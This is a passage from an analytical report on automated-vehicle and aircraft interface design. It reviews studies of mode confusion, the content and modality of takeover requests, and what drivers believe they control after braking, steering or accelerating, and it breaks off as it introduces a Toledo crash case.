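*Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) describes a study that compared two displays for a car with several levels of automation. Sixteen drivers used a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and what appeared to be Level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car.

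Drivers switched Level 2 on with one steering-wheel button. When Level 3 was available, the car offered it, and drivers had to hold down two buttons to accept and the same two to take control back. If the car could no longer detect the lane markings in Level 2, it stopped steering but still controlled the speed, so "Level 2" covered two ways of dividing the work between driver and car.

The minimal display used colours and icons and showed only what its designers thought the driver needed at that moment. The fuller display added a picture of the car and more text, and aimed to show when each system was available, what the car could do and what the driver had to do. Every participant drove with each display for about 20 minutes, in varying order.

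| Error | Drivers who made it | Times with minimal display | Times with fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off unintentionally | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Failed to switch Level 3 on | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Failed to switch Level 3 off when asked to take over | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover | 3 | 0 | 3 |

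These errors total 40 with the minimal display and 27 with the fuller one. The whole difference comes from failures to switch Level 3 off; without them, each display has 24 errors.

The minimal display said "please take over", while the fuller one added that the driver should press and hold the buttons. Without that instruction, some drivers only put their hands on the wheel, and others let go of the buttons too soon. Both groups may have believed they were driving while the hidden driver still was. The experiment probably made this error more common than it would be in an ordinary car, because participants had been told not to take over by steering or braking. Even so, leaving out those few words had a much larger effect than any other difference between the displays.

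The fuller display didn't make the modes clearer. All three cases of uncertainty after a takeover occurred with it. Three participants said the minimal display helped them because its Level 3 screen looked so different from its manual one. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but these findings suggest that a clear contrast between modes can matter more than the amount of information.

Two of the three confused drivers had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3. Instead, the car followed a simple rule and always returned to manual driving. A designer could explain this rule better on the screen or change what the car does, but Kim concludes that changes to the display alone can't solve problems caused by the logic of the transitions.

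Eleven participants preferred the fuller display and four preferred the minimal one, which some described as more modern. These preferences aren't much evidence about safety, since drivers made nearly every kind of error with both displays.

### Ford's tests of hands-free driving

Ford had encountered similar problems while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) describes internal documents that Ford gave to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

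In a 2018 Ford study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. When the system first signaled them to take the wheel by flashing a green light, 80% failed to notice, though they did notice later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and let the car leave its lane, Super Cruise would bring it back, when this was the driver's job.

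Ford tested its own unfinished system in California the following year. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% held the same false belief about who would return the car to its lane. When a simulated event required them to take the wheel, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

The two results about first warnings come from different cars with different signals, so the drop from 80% to 10% does not show that Ford's warning was better. The false belief about lane departures is more worrying because a warning may not correct it. A driver who sees the car drift and expects it to recover will wait, even with a clear view of the road and the dashboard.

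GM told The Wall Street Journal that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or customers' current familiarity with hands-free driving. It said it had validated the system over 800 million miles. Ford said that it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts before launch, and that BlueCruise now uses a camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. It also said that nearly all participants in its tests before launch understood the critical components of the system after a single drive.

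A serious objection to studies of beginners is that beginners learn quickly. In the Gothenburg study, for example, the uncertainty after takeovers occurred only at the first request. But showing understanding just after a test drive is easier than applying it months later, when the car has steered well every day and the driver has stopped thinking about the exceptions. The experienced 747 pilots knew what mode codes were for but still didn't notice false ones.

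Crash reports don't settle whether removing modes is safer than hiding them, because they don't show how often drivers mistook the mode. Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021, three of them fatal, in which it suspected its driving automation was engaged. NHTSA has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated features. According to Ford, about three dozen of these involved a crash, and nine of those involved BlueCruise. In one Ohio crash, the driver blamed a cruise-control malfunction, but Ford said its data showed that the system had been off for at least 20 seconds and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator.

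### Fewer modes to know about

All these designs kept the modes and tried to tell the operator about them. Another approach is to have fewer modes. *Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 design standard from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, recommends that an automated system keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and that designers minimise the number of modes. The FAA reasons that each mode adds flexibility but also gives the user more to remember and more opportunities for error.

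Some experimental evidence supports this. Kim cites a 2018 study in which Feldhütter and colleagues compared drivers who switched between Level 2 and Level 3 with drivers who had only one automated mode. The drivers who switched made more mode errors. As with Eom and Lee's three-mode cruise control, part of the gain follows automatically from having fewer modes to confuse. Removing a mode also removes its benefits. A car with only Level 2 never lets the driver look away, and a car with only Level 3 has to be driven by hand wherever that system can't operate.

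The number of modes does not always predict how often drivers get confused. In a later simulator study, which Kim also cites, Eom and Lee compared two ways of operating a Level 3 car. In one, drivers moved the automation up or down a level at a time. In the other, they switched steering and speed control on and off separately. Mode confusion was twice as common with the levels, although separate switches allow at least as many combinations. A likely reason is that each switch corresponded to a task the driver could see being done, whereas drivers had to work out which tasks each level covered.

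Military jets that can hover are a more radical example. In the Harrier, which entered service in 1969, the pilot's left hand sets the engine's thrust and the right hand moves the stick. In ordinary flight, thrust mainly affects speed, and the stick makes the aircraft climb or descend. To hover, the pilot uses a second lever beside the throttle to turn the engine's nozzles downwards. The thrust then holds the aircraft up, so the throttle controls height. The throttle's effect therefore depends on the angle of the nozzles, and between the two kinds of flight it affects both speed and height.

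The F-35B, the Harrier's successor in the US Marine Corps, has unified flight controls that British researchers developed on a modified Harrier. Pulling the stick back always means "up", and moving the left-hand lever forward always means "faster", whether the aircraft is hovering or flying at speed. The pilot presses a button to convert between the two, and computers then coordinate the engine nozzle, the lift fan behind the cockpit and the control surfaces.

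The F-35B gives the pilot fewer modes to track as long as its computers work, because they keep the response to the stick the same. One could still call this hiding states, since the machinery has many internal states and the pilot sees and controls fewer of them directly. But the pilot doesn't need to know where the nozzle points to predict the effect of the stick, whereas a Harrier pilot with no nozzle indicator could not predict what the throttle would do.

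The Harrier had one of the worst accident records in US military aviation. The F-35B has done better, but the two aircraft have different engines and maintenance, and decades of engineering separate them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls. Unified controls also created a temporary hazard for pilots moving from the Harrier to the F-35B. They were used to pushing the left-hand lever forward to rise from a hover, but in an F-35B this moves the aircraft forward.

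### When the simplified layer fails

Unified controls depend on computers. No pilot could coordinate the F-35B's lift fan, nozzle and control surfaces by hand, so the aircraft has redundant flight computers instead of a manual backup. If the lift fan fails in a hover, the nose can drop too fast for the pilot to react, so the ejection seat can fire automatically. This is consistent with Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to failures that happen too fast for people to handle.

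A crash in South Carolina in September 2023 shows a different weakness. An F-35B pilot had broken off an approach in heavy rain and was converting the aircraft back to ordinary flight when his helmet display and main screens failed. He concluded that the aircraft was out of control and ejected. It flew on for more than 11 minutes. Marine Corps investigators found that it had been flyable and that the standby instruments had been accurate. They attributed the crash to pilot error but acknowledged the electrical and display faults.

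The simplified controls were still working, but the pilot no longer believed they were. Fewer modes mean less to monitor in normal flight, but the pilot still needs a way to tell whether the layer that hides the complexity has failed. In this case, only the small standby instruments could have shown him, and he had to trust them during a conversion, in cloud, without his main screens.

Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when software that hides modes stops performing some of its functions. In 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the airflow. The pilot flying held the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In normal operation, the computers would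 have prevented the stall however far back he pulled the stick. The failure therefore added a mode the crew had rarely experienced just as they had to take over.

The FAA standard uses stronger language for this risk than for the number of modes. Designers "should" minimise modes, but automated systems "shall" allow manual control and safe operation if the automation fails. The standard also requires that people be able to resume control without relying on skills that the automation may have eroded. It covers systems the FAA buys, such as air traffic control equipment, and does not govern aircraft certification.

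The FAA's MOSAIC rule of July 2025 (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification) creates a category called "simplified flight controls" for some light aircraft. The pilot of such an aircraft directs its path without moving individual control surfaces or setting the engine power. The design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does, and the pilot must have a way to end the flight quickly and safely. Someone with a sport pilot certificate, which requires less training than a private licence, may fly a helicopter only if it has simplified controls.

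A pilot who has learned only on such a helicopter has no manual flying skills, so returning to conventional controls would not help. The rule therefore requires a way to end the flight instead of a way for the pilot to take over. This can work if the aircraft can still land itself or come down under a parachute after the failure, which is harder close to the ground than at altitude. The parts of the rule that cover new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so there is no accident record yet to judge it by.

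If a backup keeps the meaning of the controls the same, the pilot doesn't have to choose between flying manually and giving up. An early version of the FAA's air traffic control system STARS had a full service and an emergency service that used different mouse actions and status codes, so controllers had to learn a second interface that they would need only in an emergency. The FAA's human factors team recommended making the two interfaces the same. In an aircraft, the equivalent is a second computer that keeps "back" meaning "up" after the first one fails, even if it flies less smoothly or efficiently.

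## How much a takeover request should say

In the Gothenburg study, telling drivers to press and hold two buttons prevented most of the failures to switch Level 3 off. Those few words explained how to operate the car, so the result may not justify adding other kinds of information to every takeover request. If a request also explains why the driver must take over, what is around the car and which manoeuvre to make, the driver has to take all this in while the car approaches something it can't handle.

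| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Act now | A beep, or "Please take over" |
| Why | "Road construction ahead" |
| What is around you | "Be aware of vehicles behind you" |
| What to do | An arrow that points to the lane to move into |

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, combined the first three of these in one message. Drivers in their simulator received either "Please take over" or "Take over. Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you." with a lead time of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. The longer message takes about four seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace, so a driver who listened to all of it at the shortest lead time would have no time left to act.

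The message puts "take over" first so that a driver can act before hearing the rest, but some will wait for it to end. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, cite an experiment in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to finish before taking over, which led to a simulated crash.

The broadest evidence on what to include comes from Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*. They reviewed 25 experiments from 2013 to 2020 on cars at Level 3 or above, all of them in simulators. The interface being tested made drivers significantly faster in 17 results, significantly slower in 3, and had no significant effect in 8. (The review gives the total as 27, though these add up to 28.)

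This count is weak evidence for fuller requests, because only two of the 25 papers tested adding an explanation, while ten compared senses, such as hearing and sight. Kim and colleagues also counted a result as faster if one measure of time fell significantly and another fell only slightly.

### Sound, sight and touch

The table below shows average takeover times, in seconds, from six of the experiments that compared senses. The times are comparable only within a row, because the researchers stopped the clock at different actions. A dash means the review's table gives no time for that combination.

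| What drivers were doing, and the action timed | Visual only | Sound only | Sound and visual | Sound, visual and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet game; pressing a button (21 people) | 6.91 | 2.24 | 2.12 | 2.21 |
| Reading, calling or watching; steering or braking (101 people) | 2.29 | 1.54 | – | – |
| Reading a magazine; hands on the wheel (16 people) | 6.19 | – | 2.29 | – |
| Activity not stated; steering or braking (30 people) | 9.46 | – | 3.84 | 5.64 |
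| Tablet game; steering or braking (40 people) | – | 3.24 | 4.61 | – |
| Watching or reading; steering or braking (37 people) | – | 4.32 | 4.88 | 5.31 |

Drivers responded most slowly to purely visual requests in every experiment that tested them. In three of them, the lack of sound delayed drivers by about four to six seconds, probably because people who are looking at a game or magazine don't see a symbol elsewhere. Removing the sound is therefore a dangerous way to simplify a request.

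Removing the picture may be harmless or even useful. In the last two rows, drivers who got both a visual signal and a sound took longer to act than drivers who got only the sound, and this may have been because they looked at the display first. Drivers responded about as fast to seat vibration as to sound, but adding vibration to sound and a visual signal didn't help. In another experiment, repeating the request on the driver's own smartphone reduced the average time from 3.78 to 3.44 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

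The sense a takeover request appeals to, such as hearing, mainly affects how soon a driver looks up or reaches for the wheel. Kim and colleagues note that the differences between senses shrank later in the takeover and when drivers had more time. A sound gets the driver's attention but can't help much with the decision that follows.

### Giving a reason

The two experiments that added an explanation to the takeover request had opposite results. In one, 17 people read a magazine in a self-driving car and then heard a beep, either alone or followed by a spoken explanation. With the explanation, they put their hands on the wheel sooner and rated the request as more useful, but they didn't look at the road any sooner. In the other, with 37 people, drivers took longer to act when a symbol of hands holding a steering wheel accompanied the sound, and the researchers measured no gain in situation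 awareness.

A driver can listen to speech while looking at the road, but has to look away to read a symbol. The symbol tested here also added almost no information to the sound, so the comparison shows only that a redundant picture may slow drivers down, not that reasons do. Spoken reasons don't always speed up takeovers, though. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding a "Fog" alert slowed them, although participants felt more comfortable with it.

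Designers can also convey urgency without giving much detail. One experiment in the review compared wording at different levels of urgency, with matching vibrations. More urgent requests made drivers respond faster, but drivers sometimes failed to take control, and those who did strayed more from their lane position. If the researchers had measured only takeover time, the urgent wording would have looked like an improvement.

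In a separate experiment with 52 people, urgent requests sped up responses when drivers had 7 seconds to respond but made no significant difference when they had 3 seconds, probably because they could already see the danger. Urgent wording may therefore help least when time is shortest, even though designers would most want to use it then.

### Showing the driver where to go

Augmented reality can place guidance on the driver's view of the road, for example by colouring a lane on the windscreen. Four experiments in the review tested this. None found a significant change in how soon drivers first acted, but all found that drivers drove better afterwards, a benefit that measuring takeover time alone would not have shown.

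The meaning of the marking matters as much as its presence. In one of these experiments, with 46 people, drivers facing the same hazard saw either a red corridor over the dangerous area or a green one over the path they should take. A quarter of those who saw red braked to a stop instead of changing lanes, but no one who saw green did. All the drivers who saw green took similar paths around the obstacle. None of those who saw red checked the neighbouring corridor as they changed lanes.

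In another of the experiments, 25 people had 12 seconds to avoid a slow vehicle. A coloured carpet on the road or an arrow helped them complete the manoeuvre sooner, but a sphere marking the vehicle did not. Drivers braked sooner with the arrow, which gave the more direct instruction.

*Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain takeover request with one that advised drivers about the lanes on each side. Thirty students, none with more than three years' driving experience, played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 90 km/h. Two beeps sounded seven seconds before the car would reach a broken-down vehicle in its lane.

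One group also saw an icon of two hands on a red steering wheel. The other saw coloured lines, green on a side where the lane was clear and red where fast traffic was approaching from behind. Red lines on both sides meant the driver had to brake.

| Measure | Plain request | Request with lane advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first action | 2.75 s | 2.46 s |
| Strongest acceleration, including braking and swerving | 5.71 m/s² | 4.46 m/s² |
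| Share of time looking at the request | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Share of time looking at the mirrors | 12.4% | 6.5% |

Drivers with lane advice made clearly gentler manoeuvres. They may also have acted faster, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They looked at the request for about twice as long and at the mirrors for about half as long, in effect relying on the advice instead of checking for traffic themselves.

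Relying on the lines saves time as long as they are right. The experiment had no trials with wrong advice, so it didn't test what happens when the car misses a motorcycle in the lane it has marked green. Bainbridge argued that a person who relies on an alarm needs some way to notice when it fails. The same applies here, because a driver who skips the mirror gives up the main way to notice that the advice is wrong.

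A request can instead direct the driver's attention. In one experiment in Kim and colleagues' review, a message telling drivers to check for hazards didn't change their takeover time, but it led them to use the mirrors. In another, the seat vibrated on the side a vehicle was approaching from, and drivers changed lanes sooner and checked the mirrors more often. These requests contain less information than a green line, but the driver doesn't have to trust the car's judgement that a lane is safe.

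### Where to put the warning

A head-up display projects information into the driver's line of sight, usually on the windscreen, so the driver doesn't have to look down. Shi and colleagues found that takeover times were almost the same with a head-up display (2.67 seconds) and an ordinary instrument panel (2.69 seconds). Takeovers were faster, at 2.45 seconds, with strips of coloured lights around the edge of the driver's view, but the difference was clear only when the lights showed lane advice.

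Eye tracking suggests why. Drivers looked directly at the request for 7.6% of the time on the head-up display, 4.8% on the instrument panel and 0.4% on the light strips. With the head-up display, they also looked less at the broken-down vehicle. They were facing the road but looking at the symbol in front of it. The coloured light strips gave the same advice, but drivers didn't have to read them.

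*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared takeover requests on a head-up display with requests on a dashboard tablet mounted 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. Twenty-nine people typed city names or searched for shapes on another tablet until a warning appeared, seven seconds before a collision. They missed 15 requests on the dashboard tablet and only 3 on the head-up display. After a head-up warning, they also steered more steadily and followed the ideal path more closely.

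Average response times understate the difference between the two displays because they leave out requests that drivers missed. The averages were 2.59 seconds with the head-up display and 2.78 with the tablet. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each missed request as seven seconds, the difference grew from 0.19 to 0.62 seconds. The same omission affects the comparison between roads. Drivers who responded did so sooner in town (2.4 seconds) than on faster rural roads (2.9 seconds), but drivers missed more requests in town (11) than on the rural roads (7).

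The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because their setups differed. Shi and colleagues played beeps with every request and compared the head-up display with a panel directly behind the steering wheel. Gomaa and colleagues used a screen off to the side, and their warnings appear to have been purely visual. A better display position helps drivers notice a silent warning, but once a sound has alerted them, how long the display holds their attention matters more than where it is.

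### Whether detail makes people more aware

Colley and colleagues tested the amount of information most directly, but nobody in their study drove. They showed each of 225 people one of nine versions of a one-minute video of an automated motorway journey that ended at roadworks. In one version, the car made no takeover request. The other eight combined four levels of detail with two types of presentation, either on screen with a warning sound or with spoken messages as well.

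The least detailed request announced the takeover and counted down to it. The next level added the reason. The third included details such as the distance to the roadworks, other vehicles and the speed limit. The most detailed also highlighted relevant objects in the scene. After the video, participants answered four questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was there, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was.

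| Version | Correct answers out of 4, on screen | Correct answers out of 4, with speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | – |
| Takeover announced | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Reason added | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distance, traffic and speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Objects highlighted as well | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Colley and colleagues found that people who received very abstract takeover requests scored lower on situation awareness than people who received no request. Although the difference was not statistically significant, they conclude that very abstract requests worsen situation awareness. The announcements may have drawn people's eyes away from the road, or the difference may be due to chance. Speech brought no reliable benefit.

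The apparent advantage of detail is also doubtful, because the more detailed requests included the answer to one of the four questions. Among people whose on-screen request gave only a reason, 2 of 25 knew the speed limit, compared with 16 of 25 among those whose request included it. This accounts for the entire 0.56-point difference between the groups' average scores, 1.16 and 1.72. The two groups did equally well on the other three questions combined, so the extra detail did not make people more aware of the scene beyond telling them the speed limit.

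People who received no takeover request felt less prepared, however. On a five-point scale, they rated how able they would have been to take over at 3.24, compared with 3.92 to 4.52 in the other groups. They had answered the questions about as well as the other groups, so a request seems to have raised people's confidence more than their knowledge.

Colley and colleagues conclude from these results that announcing the takeover is enough, but the study does not support so broad a conclusion. They had told participants to follow the whole journey attentively, so even those who received no request had been watching the road for a minute. A driver looking up from a book would not know what had been happening on the road. Knowing the colour of the car in front also does not show that someone could have steered through the roadworks, as Colley and colleagues acknowledge when they call for caution.

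Their stronger argument is that a car able to detect everything the driver needs to know might not need the driver at all. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, for example, the car could detect which lane was clear and tell the driver, but for some reason couldn't move into that lane itself. A real car requests a takeover partly because it has incomplete information about the road, which is a poor basis for detailed advice.

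The argument is weaker when the car has a limit its designers set in advance. A system approved only for motorways can have a perfect view of the traffic and still need a driver at the exit. It can predict this minutes ahead, so its request doesn't have to fit into a few seconds.

### Spreading the request over stages

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this idea at motorway exits. Thirty-two people in a driving simulator received either a single request or one in three stages: information, then a warning, then a command. The requests used speech, moving images or both. With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner after being asked, were better prepared, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload.

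The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who waited until the final command before responding. The earlier stages may still have prepared the drivers who waited. Three stages usually give earlier notice as well as more information, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the extra information. This may not matter much to a designer, because spreading the message out makes room for that information.

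Giving drivers information before any takeover request is a more extreme version of the same approach. Most of the evidence that fuller interfaces improve situation awareness concerns this earlier information rather than the content of the request. Five of the experiments that Kim and colleagues reviewed measured situation awareness, and it improved in all five, significantly in four. But four of the five gave drivers the information while the car was still driving itself.

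The simplest of these experiments interrupted a film every 30 seconds to show the road ahead. Drivers were more aware of the traffic and took over sooner, but Colley and colleagues note that the interruptions also increased mental load. Passengers in a self-driving car may not tolerate such frequent interruptions for long.

In another experiment, 57 people drove through snow or fog with a seven-level indicator of how well the automation was handling the conditions. They took over sooner than drivers without it and trusted the car less, which is reasonable when the automation is performing poorly. But some information isn't worth showing. When a game device displayed messages during automated driving, people looked at roughly eight in ten of those about nearby vehicles but only two in ten of those about the car's own actions. Neither kind made them take over faster.

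Drivers may also mistake early information for a takeover request, or learn to ignore both. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) proposes keeping drivers informed of road conditions through a single sense. Takeover requests usually combine several senses, so drivers would be less likely to confuse the two. This would help them know whether they have to act, even if they miss the details.

### Requests that adapt to the driver

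Gomaa and colleagues argue that no fixed request suits every driver, so the car should choose the place and timing of its warning based on the road and what the driver is doing. This is plausible, since a driver reading a phone needs a different signal than a driver watching traffic. But both of their experiments compared fixed designs, so they show where an adaptive request might help but didn't test whether it does.

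The researchers used eye tracking to divide the 29 drivers in the display experiment into two groups. One group took about 2.75 seconds to respond with either the head-up display or the tablet. The other took 2.45 seconds with the head-up display and 2.81 with the tablet, and missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet. Since the head-up display did at least as well for both groups, using it for everyone would be simpler than having the car try to recognise drivers in the second group and move their warnings to the windscreen. The groups were also not very distinct, with a separation score of 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

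The case for adapting to the road has a different problem: Gomaa and colleagues' recommendation conflicts with their results. All the events in their experiment were hazardous, and the head-up display made drivers significantly faster only in the scenes they call low-complexity, by about three-quarters of a second. Yet they suggest showing warnings lower down for hazardous events in low-complexity surroundings.

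"Complexity" also means different things in their two experiments. City streets counted as low-complexity in the display experiment because traffic moved slowly, but as high-complexity in the experiment on time budgets because there was more traffic and more to look at. Designers need to decide which of these matters before a car can adapt to complexity.

The time-budget experiment gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over when there was no hazard ahead. Drivers felt more hurried with 4 seconds than with 12, but their speed control and steering afterwards did not differ significantly. Gomaa and colleagues treat the unused part of the time budget as a sign of takeover quality. This measure favours early requests almost by definition, because a driver who reacts in three seconds has nine seconds left from a 12-second budget but only one from a 4-second budget.

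An adaptive request is also harder to learn. A driver who has always seen warnings on the windscreen may not recognise one that appears somewhere else. Adaptation gives the car a new kind of mode, in which the same event produces a different signal depending on a judgement the driver can't see. It is worthwhile only if it helps enough to make up for this.

Sun and colleagues let the car adapt after the takeover instead. Their system uses the driver's first movements of the wheel and pedals to estimate how accurately the driver perceives distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects and how long they take to act. It then simulates the next three seconds. In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, it predicted the collision at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of cases and at least two seconds ahead in 58.5%.

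This test included only collisions, so it doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm after a good takeover. Half a second is too short for a driver to understand and act on another message, so the prediction would be more useful for triggering automatic braking than for improving the request.

### Why similar requests have opposite effects

The experiments differ first in the warning to which they add a signal. Almost any sound helps if the original warning is a silent icon, but if the driver has already heard a clear warning, another signal may only repeat it and take up time. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that adding a signal for a second sense helps or that it does harm.

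How much a request should say also depends on the manoeuvre. Lane advice is useful when the driver has to choose between braking and going left or right, but it adds nothing if the only task is to hold the wheel on an empty road. The effect of urgency depends on the road. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to them than to calmer ones.

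Researchers have tested many of these designs with similar amounts of warning. Shi and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds, as did Gomaa and colleagues in their display experiment. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator at Delft in which requests also came seven seconds before a collision. A message that helps drivers who have seven seconds of warning could be too long for drivers who have four, or needlessly brief before a planned exit.

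Sun and colleagues' experiment varied both the content and the lead time of takeover requests, over 1,312 takeovers. They used the data to build their prediction model, but comparing the short and long messages at each lead time could show how much a request should say more directly than most existing research does.

The evidence is mixed on whether what drivers were doing before a request affects how they respond. According to *Buzz Buzz*, a 2016 experiment with sound-only requests found that talking had no effect on takeover time and a minor effect on takeover quality. Traffic made takeovers slower and worse. Gomaa and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between typing and searching for shapes. Where drivers have their eyes and hands may matter more than the type of task, particularly if they have to see the request.

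Simulator studies probably make detailed requests look better than they would be on the road. Shi and colleagues explained each symbol until participants understood it, gave them two practice takeovers and then tested them on 12 more in about an hour. In Sun and colleagues' study, each participant made 32 takeovers in one session. A car owner might see a particular symbol only once in several months and have forgotten what the manual said about it.

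All this practice doesn't guarantee good driving either. Sun and colleagues analysed 200 collisions, about 57% of the total, which implies around 350 collisions in the 1,312 takeovers, or more than one in four. Because the scenario was difficult and nobody could get hurt, these rates can't be applied to real roads, and small differences between messages may not carry over either.

### What a shorter request can leave out

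For a sudden takeover, the evidence best supports a sound with a plain instruction to take over. The designer can drop a symbol that only repeats the instruction, and probably any detail that doesn't affect the driver's next action. If taking control requires an unusual step, such as holding two buttons, the request has to state it, though it would be better to design the car so that the step isn't needed.

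A reason is worth adding when it changes what the driver looks for. "Lane markings missing" suggests steering carefully, while "stationary vehicle ahead" suggests checking the distance and the next lane. Speech is better than text for giving the reason because drivers can listen with their eyes on the road. They should still be able to act safely after the first two words. No experiment in this report shows how many seconds of warning a driver needs for a spoken reason to help, so a manufacturer would have to test its own wording with the shortest warning the car can give.

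Advice about which way to go can clearly improve how people drive after a takeover, but it also has the most serious consequences if it's wrong. Until researchers have tested how drivers respond to occasional false advice, a signal that prompts them to check the dangerous side is safer than one that indicates the other side is clear.

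## Taking back one function while the machine keeps another

A takeover request alerts the driver that control is about to change hands, but drivers also take over without being asked, by braking, steering or pressing the accelerator while the automation is on. Some cars then return full control to the driver, while others return only the function the driver used and keep controlling the rest. The second case is a partial override, in which a person takes back one function while the machine keeps another.

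Partial overrides are useful because a driver who steers around a pothole may not want to lose cruise control, and one who speeds up to pass a lorry may still want the car to keep itself in its lane. But the driver ends up in a mode they may not have meant to choose, and they have to know which tasks that one movement returned to them.

### The same action in three cars

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the owner's manuals of nine cars that combine steering assistance with adaptive cruise control. Three of the manuals give quite different rules.

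| Driver's action | Tesla Model 3 (2023) | Volvo XC90 (2022) | Honda HR-V (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Both functions end | Both functions end | Cruise control ends, steering assistance continues |
| Turns the steering wheel | Steering assistance ends, cruise control continues | Both continue | Both continue |
| Presses the accelerator | Both continue | Both end if the press is long | Both continue |

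Braking ended cruise control in all nine cars but steering assistance in only five. Turning the wheel also ended steering assistance in five, but it never ended cruise control. A driver who switches from the Tesla to the Honda and brakes for a bend will therefore find steering assistance still on, while one who switches from the Honda to the Tesla will find it off.

"Continue" also covers more than one situation. Adaptive cruise control can be on and still not brake for anything while the driver holds the accelerator down. The four-mode display in Eom and Lee's experiment labelled this override state "active".

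### What drivers think they have taken back

Kim and colleagues then asked 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the United States and Britain, what they would expect. The online survey described three actions at Level 2, and the same three plus a takeover request at Level 3. For each, respondents chose whether the driver or the car would mainly be steering, keeping the distance to the car ahead and controlling the speed. Just over half had used adaptive cruise control, and 229 had used both functions.

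The table gives the share who answered that the driver would perform the task.

| Driver's action | Task | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Steering | 76.9% | 51.9% |
| | Distance | 84.8% | 74.1% |
| | Speed | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| Turns the steering wheel | Steering | 93.9% | 85.4% |
| | Distance | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| | Speed | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| Presses the accelerator | Steering | 55.6% | 40.8% |
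| | Distance | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| | Speed | 86.4% | 82.3% |

(In their text, Kim and colleagues attribute the 55.6% to people who expected the car to steer. Their chart and their regression coefficients both give it to the driver, so the table does too.)

When people used a control, most expected to take back the function it operated. At Level 2, most also expected to be steering after they braked. But they split almost evenly over whether they or the car would steer after they pressed the accelerator, and over which would control speed and distance after they turned the wheel. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know". Turning the wheel did not end cruise control in any of the nine cars, so the 46.1% who expected to control the speed afterwards were wrong about all of them.

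Drivers can be wrong about who is in control in two ways, with different consequences. If they think they control the speed but the car still does, both are acting on the same task. This can be dangerous, as when the model driver lifted off the accelerator at a red light and the cruise control carried the car through the junction. If they wrongly think the car is keeping its distance, neither the driver nor the car is doing so. At Level 2, 15.2% of respondents expected the car to keep its distance after they braked, although braking ended cruise control in every car. Another 27% expected this after they pressed the accelerator.

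The Level 3 answers are more worrying still, because people expected the car to keep more of the work. At Level 2, nearly all said they would have their hands on the wheel after any action. At Level 3, 34% said they would not have their hands on the wheel after braking, 40% said the same about accelerating, and 23% expected to let go again even after turning the wheel themselves. People agreed much more about what would happen after a takeover request. Fewer than 10% thought the car would still be doing any of the three tasks, and 95% said they would keep their hands on the wheel.

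The exact percentages may not be reliable. The survey introduced the scenarios as actions that could lead to the automation "being turned off", which probably pushed people towards answering "the driver". The word "mainly" is also ambiguous, because at Level 2 a driver with both hands on the wheel could reasonably claim to be the one steering even while the assistance is on. Few respondents had any experience of Level 3. People answering at home also couldn't feel the wheel move or the car slow down, which might correct a wrong belief within a second or two.

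Owners might also forget which pedal ends which function. According to de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, people retain a continuous skill, such as tracking a moving target, better than a procedure with separate steps. Steering is a continuous skill, but remembering what each pedal ends is closer to a procedure, and an owner who seldom brakes in mid-bend gets little practice at it.

### Toledo: an override, or none at all

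Crash investigations could show what happens on real roads when these beliefs are wrong, but only if someone can establish both what the car was doing and what the driver believed. The crash of a 2025 Ford F-150 pickup near Toledo, Ohio, shows how hard that is.

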